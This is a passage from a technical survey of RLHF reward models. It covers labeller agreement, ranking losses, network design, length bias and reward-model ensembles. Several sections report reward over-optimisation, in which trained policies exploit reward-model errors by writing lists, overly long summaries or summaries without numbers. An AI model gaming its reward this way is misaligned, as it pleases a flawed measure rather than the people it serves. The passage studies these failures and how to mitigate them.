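Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* and solved it differently. They asked each scientist to rate five AI-generated hypotheses about questions from the scientist's own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, then turned the ratings into rankings. A ranking of five contains ten pairs, but they trained the reward model only on the four pairs of neighbours. Including the other six pairs, which follow by transitivity, led to severe overfitting, with an accuracy of about 90% on training pairs and below 60% on test pairs.

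With neighbouring pairs only, the model for biology reached 69% on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The four neighbouring pairs are enough to reconstruct the ranking, but they are also the closest in quality, so a scientist is most likely to judge them inconsistently. The method drops the comparison between the best and worst hypotheses, which is probably the most reliable of the ten, while the InstructGPT method keeps it.

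### How often labellers agree

Agreement between labellers limits how well a reward model can predict any one person's choices. The rates below come from the three text projects.

| Project and task | Options | Chance level | Labellers with each other | Labellers with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | 4 | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
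| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 2 | 50% | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | 2 | 50% | 73% | – | – |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but a table in its appendix lists them as agreement between labellers. The 2020 figures involving researchers come from a subset of comparisons between summaries by one supervised model. For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77% of the time.

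Labeller agreement on Reddit summaries rose from 46% in 2019 to 72% in 2020. The switch from four options to two could account for the whole increase, even if labellers became no more consistent, because two people choosing among four options have more ways to disagree. For example, if labellers follow the softmax formula exactly and the four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, two labellers will choose the same best response 48% of the time. If they instead see a random pair of the same responses, they will agree 72% of the time.

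Subtracting the chance level does not fix this, because agreement also depends on how close the options are. In 2020, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. The unscreened InstructGPT labellers agreed more than the screened ones, possibly also because the two groups compared different responses, though the paper does not state this.

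Comparisons within a single format are more informative. On Reddit summaries in 2019, labellers agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. By 2020 the gap had disappeared, which fits the closer training and monitoring of the new labellers.

Collecting several labels for each pair can reduce noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Ziegler and colleagues suggested changing the question instead by asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary or correct it. Labellers who disagree about which of two flaws is worse may still agree that both are real.

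A reward model can also learn the habits of particular labellers. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the labellers. However, the researchers had chosen all of these labellers partly because their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, so the test provides little evidence about people with different standards.

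### Rankings as repeated choices

There is also a way to fit a whole ranking without splitting it. The Plackett-Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best response from the full set, removes it, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. Each choice follows the softmax formula. For the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the chance of the ranking in that order is

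0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313

The loss is the negative logarithm, 1.161. The best-of-four loss uses only the first of these factors. With two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

If people choose this way, splitting the ranking into pairs still leads to the right scores, because the chance that A finishes above B in the full ranking equals the Bradley-Terry probability. Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, splitting into pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge to the true scores as the data grow. They also proved that fitting the whole ranking uses large amounts of data more efficiently.

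Splitting a ranking loses little information in the simplest case, where all the responses are equally good. Under the Plackett-Luce model, one ranking of four such responses gives as much statistical information about their scores as 3.8 independent judgements of pairs drawn from the same four. Splitting the ranking reduces this to 3.6, a loss of about 6%. For a ranking of nine, splitting reduces it from 12.3 to 10.8, a loss of about 12%.

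By the same calculation, a ranking of nine responses provides only about three times as much information as a ranking of four, but adding up the pairwise losses would give it six times as many terms. The InstructGPT loss takes the average instead. This gives every prompt the same weight, which is too little for the longer rankings, but it stops a few of them from dominating the training.

### When similar responses split the vote

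Under the softmax formula, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on their scores, whatever the other options are. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show why this can be a problem, using guesses about a person's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" should each get half the choices. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' choices and leave "dog" at one half, but a softmax model that gives the three words equal scores predicts one third for each.

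Near-duplicates like these are common in text, because there are many ways to write the same answer. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, and each is shown two detailed answers and one short one. If those who prefer detail choose between the two detailed answers at random, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. The best-fitting softmax model then scores the short answer 0.29 higher than either detailed one, although most labellers prefer detail. With only one answer of each kind, the detailed answer would score 0.41 higher.

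Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens, assuming that there are two kinds of response and that people have no preference between responses of the same kind. The reward model learns to prefer the less popular kind if, in the sets that contain both kinds, the popular kind's share of the options is larger than its supporters' share of the labellers. With pairs, each kind makes up exactly half the options in those sets, so the reward model always learns to prefer the kind that the majority prefers.

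For larger sets, let ζ be the probability that the language model writes the popular kind and K the number of options. The average share is (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K). If the language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and labellers choose among four options, the share is 66%, so a 60% majority loses. A language model that tends to write what people like is therefore more at risk. With four options, though, the share never reaches 75%, so a majority of 75% or more is safe.

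The same paper tests the problem on a real reward model built from a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. All the data come from one prompt, which asks whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers, and GPT-4 wrote longer ones with some background. The researchers made two training sets of 800 questions each. Each question in the first set had one answer from each model, while each question in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

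GPT-4 also simulated the labellers. In 70% of cases, the researchers asked it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more, and in the rest as someone who wanted a concise answer. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats.

The researchers then tested each reward model on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices, which is close to the best possible when 30% of the labellers want the opposite. The model trained on sets of four predicted fewer than 50%. It tended to score the short answers higher because the short answer in a set won 30% of the choices, while each of the three long answers won about 23%.

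The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a practical reward model, but not how often it occurs with human labels. The researchers present results for only one prompt, though they report similar results for others. They fixed the ratio at three long answers to one short one, and each simulated labeller had one of two simple tastes. Real preferences vary more gradually, and people usually have some preference between two long answers. The 2019 summarisation project used best-of-four choices and shows no sign of a reversal, since the policy learned the copying that labellers favoured.

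Xu and colleagues suggest converting larger choices into pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the labellers were asked. If they name only the best answer, the natural conversion pairs the winner with each loser. In the earlier set of one short answer and three long ones, a win for the short answer then produces three pairs in its favour, but a win for a long answer produces only one pair against it. The short answer wins 56% of the pairs that match it with a long one, so the reversal remains.

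A full ranking avoids this. The 30% of labellers who want a short answer rank it first, giving it three wins, and the other 70% rank it last, giving it three losses. If the rankings are split into pairs, as in InstructGPT, the long answers beat the short one 70% of the time, which is correct. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings also puts the long answers ahead, but overestimates their win rate at about 80%. Splitting wastes a little information when the Plackett-Luce model is right, but it is more accurate here, where the model is wrong.

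Developers cannot always collect rankings. Some tools suggest several replies to a customer service worker, who sends one of them or writes a different one. Xu and colleagues point out that developers can use these choices as training data. The data shows which suggestion the worker used but not how the others compared, so if most of the suggestions are variations on one reply, the choices can still be split among them, making that reply seem less popular than it is.

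## The network that predicts the reward

The losses described so far work with any neural network that turns a clip or a response into a number. In 2017 the reward network was small and started from random weights. From 2019, OpenAI used pretrained language models thousands of times larger and replaced only their final layer.

### From 64 units to billions of parameters

The reward network for the simulated robots has two layers of 64 units each. It takes the robot's sensor readings and joint forces at one time step and outputs the reward for that step. With 30 inputs, it would have about 6,200 parameters. This is more flexible than the standard tasks require, because their true rewards are simple quadratic formulas. Christiano and colleagues chose it so that it could also learn rewards nobody knew how to write down, such as the one for a backflip.

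The Atari network takes the same four frames as the agent, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, feed a layer of 64 units and then a single output. The network has between 65,000 and 215,000 parameters, depending on how the layers treat the edges of the image.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. The vector has 1,280 numbers in the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used. The final layer normally converts this vector into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next. The researchers replaced that layer with a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers, with initially random weights, and used that sum as the reward.

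| Project | Network | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Two layers of 64 units | Random |
| Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Four convolutional layers, one layer of 64 units | Random |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Pretrained language model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3 design, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
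| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 6 billion | Model fine-tuned on public language datasets |

### What pretraining supplies

Human labels contain much less information than a reward model for text needs. The 60,000 best-of-four choices from 2019 carry at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, which is far too little to teach a network English. The models in the 2020 project had already trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text, so the labels only had to teach them which differences between summaries people care about.

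A reward model can learn simple preferences from few labels. In the style tasks that Ziegler and colleagues tested in 2019, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000, and results got worse only below 5,000. They connect this to earlier evidence that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

Pretraining does not supply the preferences themselves. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the probability a language model gives to a summary could replace a learned reward. When labellers compared two summaries from the trained policy, this probability predicted their choice no better than chance, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Using a larger language model did not reliably help.

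The Atari researchers had no comparable starting point. Ibarz and colleagues tried using layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, but this only slightly reduced the need for labels, and only in a few games.

The text projects generally started the reward model from the same model as the policy, or a close relative. The reason given in 2019 was that a reward model needs to understand language. The shared design later let OpenAI start the value network from the reward model. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that starts from the supervised fine-tuned model. According to the appendix, the final one started, "mostly for historical reasons", from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, most of them for question answering. The exact starting point seems to matter little, since starting from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model gave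 similar results.

### Preventing overfitting

In the control work, the reward model trained repeatedly on the same few thousand labels. Under the full schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, it processed each of its 6,800 labels more than 7,000 times on average. Even a small network can memorise its training examples with this much repetition, so the researchers combined several methods to limit memorisation.

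Christiano and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights and so discourages extreme fits. The right strength changes as labels accumulate, so they held out about 37% of the labels as a validation set and adjusted the penalty automatically so that the loss on this set stayed 10% to 50% higher than the training loss. If the training loss was 0.40, for example, they strengthened the penalty when the validation loss went above 0.60 and weakened it when the loss fell below 0.44.

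The practice of leaving 37% of the labels out of training probably comes from the ensemble used in 2017. Each network in that ensemble trained on labels drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about that share. Ibarz and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a single network but still left out 37%, so the network trained on less than two thirds of the labels.

The Atari networks also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch. The 2018 project added random noise to the pixels and a penalty on large predicted rewards. There is little evidence about which of these defences mattered. Christiano and colleagues ran an ablation without the L2 penalty but do not comment on it in their discussion of the results.

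The text projects relied mainly on a single pass through the data to limit overfitting, and Ziegler and colleagues turned dropout off. In a single pass, the network sees each comparison only once, so memorising earlier answers does not help it. The InstructGPT reward model overfitted quickly when trained for several passes, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

The supervised InstructGPT models, by contrast, trained for 16 passes over their data. Their validation loss got worse after the first pass, but further passes improved both their reward model scores and labellers' ratings of their answers. A single pass is still common for reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, trained its family of open reward models for one pass.

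### Why the reward model and policy stayed separate

Since the policy and reward model start from the same network, they could in principle share all but their final layers. Ziegler and colleagues expected this to save computation, because both could use the same pass through the network. They also hoped that learning to write better text would help the network evaluate it, making the reward harder for the policy to exploit.

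Several attempts to share parameters between the policy and the reward model failed, and the researchers blamed the imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had 2 million episodes. Because the policy's updates kept changing the shared parameters, the reward model would have needed many passes over its labels to stay accurate, and it would then have overfitted. The researchers therefore used separate networks. Whenever they retrained the reward model on new labels, they started from the original language model, not from the current policy.

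Ibarz and colleagues had already tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model on Atari, but it destabilised training, and so did copying weights from the policy to the reward model. The case for sharing was arguably stronger on Atari, because both networks had to learn to recognise objects on the screen from scratch. Neither paper gives figures, but the same idea failed with two very different kinds of network.

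### Accuracy and size

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, about as much as making the model 3.6 times larger.

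Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single person. A reward model could in principle do better, because it can learn what most labellers prefer, while each label reflects one person's judgement. A model that always predicted the most popular choice would be right about 83% of the time, according to the earlier estimate from agreement rates.

In the 2020 project, the reward model was as large as the policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network. Using a reward model and value network of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary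 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies.

### Edited summaries and the bias towards length

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what their reward models had learned. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers choose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. In another test, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary. The table uses the figures from the paper's appendix, which differ slightly from those in the main text.

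| Preferred version | 1.3-billion model | 6.7-billion model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved summary, all edits | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Improved summary, edit made it longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Improved summary, edit made it shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Original over swapped roles | 93.1% | 97.4% | – |
| Post title over the title written twice | 84.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Reference over reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% | – |

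The reward models were nearly as good as people at recognising improvements, and they rarely failed to detect swapped roles. They still made odd mistakes. For example, one summary described a friend smashing the writer's phone and ended with the loss of "a good friend". When a labeller corrected the last word to "phone", the model's score for the summary fell by 0.64.

The reward models also favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did. People preferred the improved summary 12 percentage points more often when the edit lengthened it than when the edit shortened it, perhaps because the lengthening edits were better. For the larger model, the difference was 23 points. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards long summaries more than the labellers' choices justify.

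The last two rows show that a larger model does not fix every weakness. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was much worse than the smaller one at rejecting a repeated title, but much better at rejecting an added request for advice in a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many of those asked for advice, so the smaller model may have learned that such a request usually belongs in a summary.

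### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Many open reward models still use the 2019 design. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes several, including Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 80,000 pairs. Another, ArmoRM, predicts 19 separate qualities. These models score a finished response in one pass, which takes much less compute than generating text.

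Preference datasets have grown well beyond the 60,000 labels of 2019, partly because AI systems now do much of the labelling. The collection used in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) has nearly 800,000 examples. Its largest part, UltraFeedback, has 340,025 examples, judged by GPT-4. InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million preference pairs from people and AI systems.

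More pairs do not guarantee a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained one on almost all the popular open datasets, and it did worse than one trained on the paper's own curated mixture. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used only 82,000 pairs for its reward model. It made some of them harder by having a stronger language model write the bad response and a weaker one write the good response, so that the reward model could not simply favour the stronger model's response. *WildReward* (2026) used no preference pairs and trained its reward models on user feedback from real conversations. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters outperformed some 70-billion-parameter reward models.

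Generative reward models keep the language model's original output layer and output their judgement as text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models that write a critique from models whose score is the probability of a verdict token, such as "yes". Writing out the reasoning lets a model check a calculation or test code step by step before giving a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained models of this kind with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 420,000 pairs, many built from questions with checkable answers.

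*RightDiff* (2026) first trained its model to imitate 50,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Such pairs give reinforcement learning both successes and failures to learn from.

*RRC* (2026) compared the two designs using the same 3-billion-parameter starting model and the same labels. The generative model ranked responses much more accurately, but its scores were less suitable for reinforcement learning. After it had written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict was often close to 0 or 1, so it no longer showed how much better one response was than another. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the designs. One language model writes the reasoning, and a copy of it with an added, randomly initialised scalar output scores the responses using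 that reasoning.

Newer benchmarks also test for the length bias found in 2020. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model can detect small differences in content when length and style favor the worse answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with its successor of the same size. The score rose only from 93.1 to 93.7 on RewardBench, an older general test, but from 72.1 to 82.6 on RM-Bench. The successor had both better data and a newer starting model, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

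*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a baseline that ranks responses only by length. It picked the correct solution to programming problems 31% of the time, so a reward model with a strong length bias would often reward faulty code.

Predicting people's choices is still difficult. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model matched the human choice on 57% (coding) to 71% (mathematics) of pairs, and a proprietary one on 72% to 88%, depending on the domain. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to different users' preferences, and the best picked the right response only 49% of the time.

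Benchmark accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the models' responses. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that voters liked less.

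## Ensembles of reward models

The 2017 project used the average of three reward networks as the policy's reward, and used disagreement among the three to choose which clips to show people. OpenAI's later text projects used one reward model at a time. Researchers returned to ensembles in 2023, mainly to stop policies from exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

### Three networks, one reward

Christiano and colleagues built the ensemble in three steps. First, they drew a separate training set for each network by sampling the stored comparisons at random with replacement (bootstrapping). Each set left out about 37% of the comparisons, so the networks learned from somewhat different answers.

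Second, the researchers normalised each network's rewards separately so that a network with a wider spread of rewards would not count for more. Third, they averaged the three rewards at every time step and gave the policy the result.

Averaging cancels part of each network's error. If three networks make independent errors with a typical size of 1, their average has a typical error of 0.58. The gain in 2017 was probably smaller, because the three training sets overlapped and the networks would have made some of the same mistakes.

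### Choosing clips by disagreement

The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to show labellers. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and each network predicted which clip in each pair the labeller would prefer. The software then kept the 10% of pairs on which the predictions varied most. For an Atari game with 5,500 labels, this means drawing about 55,000 candidate pairs.

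Suppose three networks predict that the first clip has a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The variance of these predictions is 0.107. If all three networks predict 0.5, the variance is zero. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the predictions differ only in the first, where a label could help to reduce the disagreement. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data can reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the answers themselves, as when two clips are equally good.

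Christiano and colleagues described the method as a crude approximation and wrote that the software would ideally estimate the value of the information in each answer. Disagreement is only a rough guide to that value, because the networks may disagree most about strange situations that the policy will rarely encounter again. With only three networks, a candidate can also have high variance by chance, and keeping the top tenth favours such candidates.

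Two ablations concern the ensemble. One kept the three networks but chose clips at random. The other trained a single network and also chose clips at random, because measuring disagreement requires at least two networks. Comparing the full method with the first ablation isolates the effect of selecting clips by disagreement, and comparing the two ablations isolates the effect of averaging the networks' predictions. Comparing the full method with the single network mixes the two effects.

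The researchers reported the results as learning curves for individual tasks, averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. They give no numerical results in the text for either ablation, and say only that selection by disagreement "actually impairs performance" in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the 2017 results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. The ablations used error-free labels from a program, so they also could not show whether averaging protects the reward from human errors.

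### From three networks to one

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble in the next Atari project. They wrote that they would ideally choose clips by uncertainty, but that the 2017 method did no better than uniform random choice and slowed the reward model's updates. They gave no figures and did not say whether averaging several networks had improved the reward itself.

Ziegler and colleagues described a single reward model for text and gave no reason for dropping the ensemble. They were still interested in choosing which examples to label, and suggested that future projects collect labels in batches, partly because researchers had already developed many methods for selecting a batch.

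Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with between 3 and 10 random seeds and used only the one that did best on validation data. They explained that the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer affected the results. An ensemble would have averaged over this variation instead.

The team had already trained the extra models, so the computation needed to train them cannot fully explain the choice. The memory needed to run them may have mattered more. At the team's 32-bit precision, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 27 gigabytes of memory and three take about 80, alongside a policy and a value network of the same size. A 2017 robot network takes about 25 kilobytes. The team updated both the policy and the value network four times on each batch of summaries, so by a rough count two more reward models would have added less than a tenth to the computation.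 None of the text papers discusses this trade-off, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Conservative scores against over-optimisation

Interest in ensembles revived because of over-optimisation, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. This happens when the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. If the members of an ensemble overrate different responses, their disagreement can reveal these errors.

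Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to rₖ of k reward models:

Mean: R = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

Worst case: R = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement lowers a response's score. The table applies the formulas to two invented responses, with λ = 0.5. Four of the five models give response B a low score, but the fifth gives it a score that is much too high.

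| | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Response B | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 5.0 | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.61 |

The mean favours B, so a policy trained on it would still learn to exploit the fifth model. Both conservative scores favour A.

The worst-case score needs no tuning, but a low score from a single model can rule out a good response. Suppose five models score one response 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and all give another 1.5. The worst-case score favours the second response, although four of the five models score the first higher. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score favours the first, which gets 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 against 1.5 for the second. However, λ has to suit the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

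The experiments followed a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and had learned from human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and much smaller reward models were then trained on those labels. In half of the conditions, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

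The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers did not use bootstrapping, because training on less data makes each member worse.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the reward model is used to select one. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% when the labels were correct and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The conservative scores showed no over-optimisation in either case. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when some labels were wrong, as the example of response B suggests.

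The results were weaker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used in its text projects. The conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which made the final policy considerably worse.

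The researchers also measured how much the members disagreed during PPO. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses on which at least one member was wrong. Adding a fourth member noticeably improved results, and a fifth usually added little.

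This is good evidence that ensembles remove errors that vary by seed, but the design made success easier than it would be with human labels. The researchers reversed labels at random, whereas human errors often follow a pattern, such as a preference for length. They also used the gold model both to produce the labels and to score the results. If the gold model overrated a certain style and the whole ensemble learned to do the same, this shared error would have appeared as an improvement.

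### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data and varied how much the members had in common. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

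The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Validation accuracy, which Stiennon and colleagues used to choose among seeds, is therefore a weak predictor of how a reward model will behave once a policy is optimised against it.

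When one reward model picked a response, others fine-tuned from the same base tended to rate it highly too, while models with a different base rated it significantly lower. This gap did not disappear in larger models. Reward models that share a base therefore make some of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a response is good.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them in best-of-n sampling. They used a larger reward model to estimate how often the chosen summary beat one from the supervised starting policy.

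| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models fine-tuned from one base, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five separately pretrained models, mean score | 90.0% |

Ensembles fine-tuned from one base model gained less than half as much as ensembles of separately pretrained models. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, and it also favoured ensembles over single models. Separate pretraining kept its advantage on summaries, but the differences between types of ensemble were not significant in best-of-n sampling on a chatbot task.

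In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with separately pretrained ensembles. For these ensembles, the larger reward model detected it only at the smallest size. PaLM 2 detected more of it, so the larger reward model probably missed some errors that it shared with the ensembles.

How the ensemble combined its scores mattered less than which reward models it contained. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with reversed labels, perhaps because random label errors make extreme scores more common.

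The minimum also depends on each model's zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the loss, but it can change which model's score is the minimum. Suppose one model gives two responses 10 and 9, and another gives them 0 and 2. The minimum is the second model's score for both responses, so the first model has no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to both of a model's scores doesn't change the difference between the responses' averages. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero, which gives the models a common zero point.

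Even separately pretrained ensembles failed when all the members liked the same bad feature:

- On the chatbot task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were in list format, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
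- When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them harder to get wrong.

The statistics of averaging explain part of this. If each member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then the error of the average has variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With five members and independent errors, the variance of the average score falls to 0.2 s². With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.6 s², and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.5 s². Averaging does not reduce a bias that every member shares. If all five models add 0.5 to the score of any list, their average is also raised by 0.5, and the bias adds no variance between them. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores therefore do not remove the bias either.

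*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this argument by proving that, as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward. If the members' errors average out to zero, this is the policy that people want. If the members share a bias, it is the policy that is best for the biased reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why disagreement among ensemble members doesn't reveal their shared errors. Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

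### Cheaper ensembles

Pretraining five language models only to score responses is rarely practical, and running five full reward models also takes a lot of compute. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the compute needed.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one language model with three final layers, each of which computes its own score. The reward is the lowest of the three. Each extra layer adds a few thousand parameters, whereas another full model would add 1.3 billion. In PPO runs scored with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design performed about as well as an ensemble of three full models and was less prone to over-optimisation than a single model. It needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each full model in the ensemble.

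The result is somewhat surprising, because the three scores come from the same internal representation of the text and so can't differ much. The researchers suggest that taking the minimum may restrain high scores in general. The experiment again used a gold model from the same family as the reward models, so it provides little evidence about shared biases.

Other groups have used adapters, small sets of additional weights trained on top of a frozen language model, so that the ensemble members share one model and each adds only its own adapter. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues instead averaged the weights of several fine-tuned reward models, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

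| Version | Pretraining runs | Full networks in memory | Can measure disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained members | One per member | One per member | Yes |
| Members fine-tuned from one base | One | One per member | Yes |
| Adapters on one base | One | One | Yes |
| Several final layers | One | One | Yes |
| Averaged weights | One | One | No |

All the cheaper versions save money by sharing a base, which is also what limited the fine-tuned ensembles in Eisenstein's experiments.

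### Choosing which text to label

Active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples for people to label, could save a great deal of labeling work on text. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person more than four years.

Their test used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The members of the ensemble started from the same 417-million-parameter language model, with different random final layers and different resampled data. At each step, the software drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for one of them, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways of choosing:

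- at random;
- the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%;
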